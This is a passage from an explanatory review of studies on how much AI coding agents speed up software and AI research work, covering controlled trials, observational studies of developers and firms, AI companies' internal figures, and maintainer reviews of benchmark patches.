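The price is that the pilot can't show whether either model made people faster than they would have been without AI. For the same task and the same target,

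speed with Fable 5 / speed without AI = 1.8 × (speed with Opus 4.6 / speed without AI)

and the pilot measures only the 1.8. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead made them half as fast, they would still be 10% slower with Fable 5 than with no AI at all. That seems unlikely for a task of this kind, but the pilot alone doesn't rule it out.

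METR could repeat the experiment with each new model and multiply the speedups. If a later model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 on the same task, it would be 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. But errors would build up with each comparison, and the task would eventually become too easy to distinguish the models. The result would also measure progress since Opus 4.6. To measure the benefit of having AI, someone would have to compare at least one of these models with a group working without AI.

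The 2026 trial at the Indian IT services company, which includes a group without AI, could make that kind of connection for its own tasks. METR's figure would still apply only to speeding up a script, which is closer to a benchmark than most research is because the goal is clear from the start and a computer can measure progress toward it. A model that is 1.8 times as fast at that task might help much less with deciding which experiment to run next or whether a surprising result is a mistake, because those decisions have no such measure of progress.

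## Observational studies of developers and software firms

Observational studies avoid the main problem of METR's second trial, because nobody has to give up AI. Researchers analyze records of work that people did anyway, sometimes covering tens of thousands of developers over several years. But selection effects can distort the results, so researchers have to estimate what adopters would have done without the tool.

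### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose some of a company's developers start using an agent in June and the rest don't. The table shows how many pull requests the average developer in each group merges per month.

| | Before June | After June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who start using the agent | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Developers who don't | 8 | 10 | +2 |

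Comparing 18 with 10 would make the agent look too good, because its users were more productive to begin with. Comparing 18 with 12 would also be unfair, because everyone's output rose. The method subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (18 − 12) − (10 − 8) = 4

Without the agent, its users would presumably have gone from 12 to 14 pull requests, so the agent raised their output by 4, or 29%. This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent. If both would instead have grown by the same *percentage*, the users would have reached 15 without it, and the gain would be 20%.

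The assumption fails if, for example, developers start using an agent because a big project is about to begin. Researchers look for such problems by checking whether the groups' outcomes were already diverging before adoption. They also run placebo tests, which apply the method where there should be no effect, such as at a made-up adoption date. Neither check can detect another change that happens at the same time as adoption.

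When people or firms adopt a tool at different times, researchers can compare those that have adopted it with those that have not yet done so. Economists call this a staggered design.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 a US export control directive cut off all customers for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances regardless of their choices. Developers normally decide for themselves when to change models, but the suspension forced some of them to change.

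Some pull requests on GitHub include a line naming the Claude model that helped write them. Hua used this line to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. During the suspension, most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, while Fable 5 had scored 80.0%.

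The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. It was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had access to Fable 5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, especially after it became available again, when only 27% of their pull requests named it. Adjusting for this gives an estimated effect of 2.7 points among pull requests that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

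Hua also ran a placebo test that compared the suspension with the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. Nobody had the model in either period, so the difference should be about zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but larger than the main estimate. Ordinary fluctuations could therefore hide an effect of a point or two, or be mistaken for one.

The second part of the study covers five upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between April and September 2026. Each new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the one it replaced. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points from the week before the release to the week after (−1.9 to +0.2). Over six upgrades, Hua found that developers who switched gained 2.4% in weekly merged pull requests relative to those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). These developers chose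 to switch, so this part is weaker causal evidence than the suspension.

Hua's study does at least compare developers with themselves. When Hua pooled everyone's pull requests from seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for those naming Opus 4.8 than for those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and project, the gap was only 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance. A leaderboard based on pooled merge rates would have ranked Opus 4.8 above Fable 5, the stronger model, largely because of who used each one.

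### What a merge rate can show

Hua's title claims more than the merge rate can support. Developers who switched models had merged 94.5% of their pull requests in the week before an upgrade, so the rate could have risen by at most 5.5 points. About 84% of these developers had merged every pull request, so their rate could not rise.

Most of the merges also involved no outside judgment. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it was under half an hour. A merge in this data mostly means the author considered the work finished, which is a much weaker test than a blind review by a project's maintainers.

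The merge rate also does not measure how long the work took, how hard it was or what it was worth. Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a week and merges 19. If a better model halves the time she needs for each one and she spends the time she saves on design work, she still merges 19 a week and her merge rate is still 95%. Hua's results are therefore compatible with METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 needed 45% less time than people with an older model to reach the same result.

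Because of the ceiling, Hua tried outcomes with more room to change. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 75%, and access to Fable 5 changed it by 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8). After the upgrades, the share of pull requests with a failed automated check, such as a test, rose by 0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). Hua also measured the weekly count, which has no ceiling. Together, these results make a large, immediate increase in merged work unlikely. But the interval for the weekly count includes a 10% gain, and a week may be too short for people to learn what a new model can do.

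Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already handle, which would explain both the high merge rate and the lack of improvement. If so, the hard problems that separate models on a benchmark are rare in the work people give to agents. After the upgrades, pull request descriptions didn't get longer, and the share of pull requests that added new features didn't clearly change. These are crude measures of difficulty, but they show no sign that developers quickly moved on to harder tasks.

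The sample is also unusual because only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Even the Fable 5 users included a Claude line in only about 7% of their pull requests during the suspension, and Hua could not see which tools they used for the rest.

Later changes to merged code are better evidence of its quality than the merge itself. Developers sometimes revert (undo) a change, but too rarely to distinguish two models in a sample of this size. The Fable 5 users and their colleagues reverted 17 of the users' 5,878 merged pull requests within 30 days. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five agents' pull requests in popular projects with human ones. The odds of a revert ranged from half the human level for the best agent to 31% above it for the worst. Agents' code needed no more follow-up work per line than human code, although this may be because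 people gave agents small, well-specified tasks.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated what engineers gained from starting to use an agent, whereas Hua compared one model with another. In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who used either one in the week of January 5 merged an estimated 24.0% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

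The method is related to difference-in-differences, but it compares adopters with a weighted mix of engineers who never tried the tools, rather than with their plain average. The researchers fitted the weights to the adopters' record over the previous 15 months, then used the mix to predict what the adopters would have done after January without the tools. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%), close to the zero expected if the method works.

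These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a command-line agent, not from AI as a whole. Some of it may also reflect selection, since people who try a new tool in its first week are probably keener than most, and some may have tried it because they had a lot of coding ahead. The placebo test would not detect a busy spell that began in January.

The researchers also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. AI probably doesn't account for all of this difference. An engineer who is on vacation from Monday to Wednesday has fewer days to use an agent or write code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the weeks of heavy use may also have contained easier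 tasks, and they don't treat the pattern as proof of cause and effect.

In the same kind of comparison, engineers who used only Copilot CLI gained 24.9% in weeks when they used it (23.0% to 26.8%), while those who used only Claude Code gained 11.4% (9.4% to 13.6%). This is surprising because developers outside Microsoft generally preferred Claude Code at the time. The researchers, who disclose that they are Microsoft employees, suggest that people used the tools for different tasks or that Copilot CLI was better adapted to how Microsoft works.

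### Editor assistants and autonomous agents

An agent may help less if developers already have another AI tool. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, tested this on open-source projects that had begun accepting pull requests from autonomous agents such as OpenAI's Codex. They found no trace of an AI code editor in 401 of the projects, while developers in another 117 had used one, such as Cursor, before they first used an agent. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

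| Change after agents arrived | No AI editor | AI editor first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Warnings from code-checking software | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Complexity of the code | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

The difference in commits is unlikely to be chance, but earlier AI use may not be the reason. The projects that had used an AI editor were much more popular, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) against 68, and popular projects may be slower to accept changes. The 36% gain may also be too high, because the researchers included only projects with at least ten pull requests from agents, which leaves out those that tried an agent once or twice and gave up.

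The increase in complexity is a reason for concern about the quality of the extra code, but agents may not have caused all of it. In the projects with an AI editor, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first agent's pull request.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger effects among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used Copilot, and measured output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 made 36% more commits (30% to 42%). Those who adopted agents in 2025 made 109% more commits themselves (104% to 114%), and autonomous agents added commits equal to another 34% of the developers' earlier output (29% to 38%).

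These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who code very little. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The estimated effect of working with agents was 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active.

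Timing is the other main concern, since people often adopt new tools when they are about to do a lot of work. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits also rose 23% in the long run. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias. That is too small to explain a gain of 109%, but it could account for much of the 36% gain from autocomplete.

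Demirer and colleagues also found that, among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Hua found no such jump after later model releases, but the two results are hard to compare. Hua measured merged pull requests over two weeks, not commits over months, and used a comparison group working with other Claude models at the same time. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with similar developers from a year earlier, so their estimate could include the effects of anything else that changed for Claude Code users that autumn.

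### Code review as a bottleneck

Commits still have to go through pull requests and review before users get a new version of the software, called a release. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrank between commits and releases.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
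| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% (+2% to +18%) | +20% (+15% to +25%) |

They explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one, such as a person's time spent on review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and nothing else changes, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

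[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ describes how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and σ describes how easily extra code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ were one half, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The formula holds human effort fixed, but developers can put the time they save into reviewing, so the actual limit should be looser. The table may also exaggerate the drop. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the first row. The last row includes only people who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, a minority of the sample, so the first and last rows partly describe different developers.

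Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern inside companies. Their data cover 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. After a firm adopted AI agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects of 12%, 9% and 5%, and of these only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

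Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed projects and resolved issues, which firms close once the code is in use. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could be due to chance, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. The issues don't seem to have become bigger. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average prediction didn't change. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

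This is the best evidence here that extra code doesn't automatically become extra software, because it follows the same firms' work from the first lines of code to the finished product. Its main assumption is that firms that adopted AI early would otherwise have developed like those that adopted it later. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks and legal approval take. That is plausible, but a firm that approves software quickly may also be better run. The estimates are averages that include employees who never used the tools, which makes all the effects smaller but doesn't explain why finished work rose less than code.

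Firms can also relieve the bottleneck by having people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

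How much of this came from AI is uncertain. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that developers' own use of AI raised their output by 46%. The rest of the increase occurred among both AI users and non-users, and could have come from company-wide changes such as automated review. Their estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and the lower ones are not statistically significant. The gain from adoption was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% is statistically uncertain. This pattern fits the idea from METR's first trial that AI helps less in old code.

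The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share checked by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The merge rate hardly changed, but He and colleagues point out that it is a poor measure of quality once review becomes lenient or automated. Reverts didn't become more common either. That is more reassuring, although counting reverts would miss defects that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

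## AI companies' records of agents doing their own research work

The companies that build AI agents also use them for their own research and keep records of that work that few outsiders see. The records cover real tasks and the newest agents, including some the public can't use. But they rarely include a control group, and each company decides what to measure and publish.

### OpenAI's task-completion figures

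In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The company's November post, *Research acceleration* (2026), also reports that success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

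In a September post on the same subject, OpenAI explained how it had judged success until then. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure when it could determine the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose 100 tasks had clear outcomes, 46 of them successes, and 50 more were uncertain. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably easier to specify and check than the rest, as benchmark tasks are.

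Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, based on what they thought was worth delegating, and between January and August they gave agents much more monitoring of runs, which agents do best. If agents had always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% just because monitoring grew from none of the tasks to 39% of them. The agents probably did improve, since success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but the doubling of the overall success rate may overstate the improvement. It could also understate the improvement, because researchers were delegating higher-level work, and grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for that.

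The 46% also excludes tasks that agents finished with some help. In the six months before the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

Benchmarks suggest that agents can handle longer tasks than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. OpenAI's October figures imply a time horizon of roughly two to four hours for unaided research work. The comparison hints at a realism gap but doesn't measure it, because the models and tasks differ and because a researcher who knows OpenAI's systems does a job faster than a newcomer would, so the same job counts as a shorter task.

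OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so a system could meet it and still fail at half of the much shorter tasks it attempts.

The company's other figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. That figure reached $2,400 by October. An agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to these totals as one that succeeds. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the available computing power had grown too.

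A drop in researchers' requests for help is a smaller piece of evidence but may be more informative. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. Agents were apparently solving problems that people used to bring to colleagues. But high-level planning remained a tiny share of what agents wrote.

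### Research led by Claude at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on how they classify work as led by Claude. If a researcher chooses a question and Claude designs and runs the experiment, a rater could reasonably credit either one with leading.

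Anthropic also tested research judgment by comparing Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may choose worse than usual at such moments, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall. Gentic.news reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46% because the two companies chose and scored their tasks differently.

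### From eight times the code to less than twice the research

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In a July 2026 METR note, researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research the extra code represents. The note gives his own view, and others at METR disagree with it.

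Kwa starts from the fact that coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, a standard economic model gives

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If β is one half and other work doesn't change, eight times as much code multiplies output per researcher by √8, or about 2.8. Each doubling of code raises output by only about 41%, because thinking, planning and writing haven't sped up.

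Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.8 times the labor makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55).

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa roughly estimates that the ten developers in METR's first trial who completed issues both with and without AI added 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI. The table repeats the calculation with that correction.

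| | All code counts equally | AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 8 | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of research | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that old level over the next two quarters. The later models don't seem to write much wordier code, so most of that rise must have another cause.

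Researchers may now produce a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. AI might also speed up work on low-stakes code much more than work on important code. Adjusting for that difference, Kwa estimates that output per researcher is 2.3 to 2.7 times its old level, before any correction for wordy code.

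The model could also be wrong about how well code substitutes for other work, but output per researcher would still be close to 2.8 times its old level. If extra code is nearly useless without more thinking, researchers should move their time from coding to thinking. To merge eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding over 20 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, researchers should code nearly all day, and AI would need to make coding only about four or five times as fast.

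This argument assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly. That is questionable, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kwa also concedes that people may write more code because it has become more fun. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

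### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

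METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models scored too low on the index, which would make some of the apparent acceleration a measurement error.

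The result also depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

The index is still made up of benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR studied a real workplace, but the best public measure of that workplace's output is a set of test scores.

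METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration in AI progress to a different cause, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

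In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, asks how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better methods and half from training models with more computing power. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor.

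With other plausible inputs, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. That is far above Kwa's 2.5. Agents improved between the two estimates, and Kwa counted only their help with code. The gap also comes from Kwa's and Cotra's different models of research, neither of which has been tested against data like METR's.

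### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind has similar agents, but in October it reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

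By September, AI made 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests counted as fully autonomous. According to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), "fully autonomous" meant fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so an agent that needed two rounds still counted. The commentary puts the AI-written share of code at Anthropic and OpenAI at 80 to 90%. DeepMind had a similar share and found no speedup, so this share is a poor indicator of the pace of research.

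*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it often means AI building them without human help.

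Both accounts could be true. If progress gets harder each year, AI might be keeping it steady, and a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with the October explanation for Argon's score, which credited computing power and investment. The October report is at least based on a measurement, so it is the better evidence for the period it covers.

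### Access to the data and interest in the answer

Only the companies can see most of this evidence. They sell agents, so reporting a large speedup is good advertising. Anthropic also has a reason to report a smaller one, because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but smaller than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that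 the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In an earlier review in May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

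These reviews show why outside access is valuable, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is plausible, and METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted and to share its main conclusions. But according to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

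## Maintainers' reviews of code that passed benchmark tests

Hua's developers mostly merged their own pull requests, so their merge rates are weak evidence of whether anyone else would have accepted the code. In March 2026, METR published a study of agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. It changed only how the solutions were graded, replacing the benchmark's hidden tests with reviews by project maintainers, who help decide what code a project accepts.

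### How the maintainers reviewed the code

METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (sets of edits) from agents built on five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged.

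The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They could sometimes have guessed, since AI code has recognizable patterns and the human patches were public. They also reviewed several solutions to the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more lenient, but METR found no sign of this.

The reviews took place on GitHub and differed from normal ones in two ways. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' automated checks, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. The second difference favored the agents. The maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

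Of the 296 AI patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. For its main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It used the 31 that failed to check that assumption.

### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had once merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about finishing touches. To allow for this, METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by the human one:

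corrected rate = agent's acceptance rate / human acceptance rate

If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its corrected rate is 34% divided by the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, or 50%. An agent whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Test scores need no correction because every human patch passes the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject good code at the same rate whether a human or an AI wrote it. The corrected rate overstates the agents' performance if maintainers also accept some bad patches by mistake, and understates it if they recognized some of the human patches and judged them more leniently.

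### How far acceptance fell below test scores

The corrected acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures imply the following averages across the five models:

| Measure | Share of agents' patches |
|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 58% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% |
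| Accepted by maintainers, corrected | 34% |

According to METR's summary, roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge, even after the correction. By these averages, maintainers rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or about 40% after the correction.

With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, which is still large.

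It also varied by project, with 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx, and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't show whether their results reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own strictness.

### Why they rejected it

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors that the tests had missed.

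The reasons for rejection differed between models. More of Claude 4 Opus's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its acceptance rate was hardly higher because many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests almost as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet (61 patches compared with 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

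METR also expressed both results as time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. Most tasks in the benchmark are short, so these figures depend on extrapolation. METR trusts them only as evidence that the difference is large.

### Whether the gap was widening

Corrected acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to be narrowing.

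The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates can widen even if maintainers keep rejecting the same share of passing code. Suppose they always accept 60% of the patches that pass. If the test score rises from 30% to 70%, acceptance rises from 18% to 42%, and the gap grows from 12 percentage points to 28.

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argues that even a tenfold gap doesn't last long when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder. At that rate, a model's time horizon based on maintainers' reviews would grow from 8 minutes to 50 in about 8 to 16 months. This assumes that maintainers' acceptance of AI code improves as fast as test scores do, which the study was too small to establish.

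### One attempt without feedback

Because the agents had only one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions. All the patches also came from one fairly simple scaffold.

These limits matter less for the study's main purpose, which was to test how people commonly interpret benchmark scores. An agent that scores 60% can't necessarily resolve 60% of a project's issues without further help. But the newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the study's rejection rates can't be applied to the agents of late 2026.

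### An earlier study of larger tasks

The March study followed a smaller one, METR's *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 issues from METR's first developer trial. Fifteen came from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing library for Python. Human developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. Their solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study.

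An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not work correctly.

One patch added a function that runs a piece of code on every item in a list. The reviewer found no fault with the function's core behavior, but marked the patch down for its tests, documentation and formatting, and estimated that it needed another 30 minutes of work. The agent's function returned the list, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what the function should return, and the tests didn't check its return value.

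None of the 15 patches was mergeable, but a sample this small could produce that result by chance even if nearly 20% of such patches were mergeable. The study also had no human baseline, and its reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. The larger tasks and the requirement to include tests probably explain much of the difference from the later results.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. In the trial, developers took longer when they could use AI, even though the 42-minute average suggests that starting from an agent's patch would cut the time for a 1.3-hour issue almost in half. One likely reason is that the reviewers made their estimates with the finished human solution in front of them. A developer has to write the instructions, wait for the agent, and then find the faults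 without a finished solution.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

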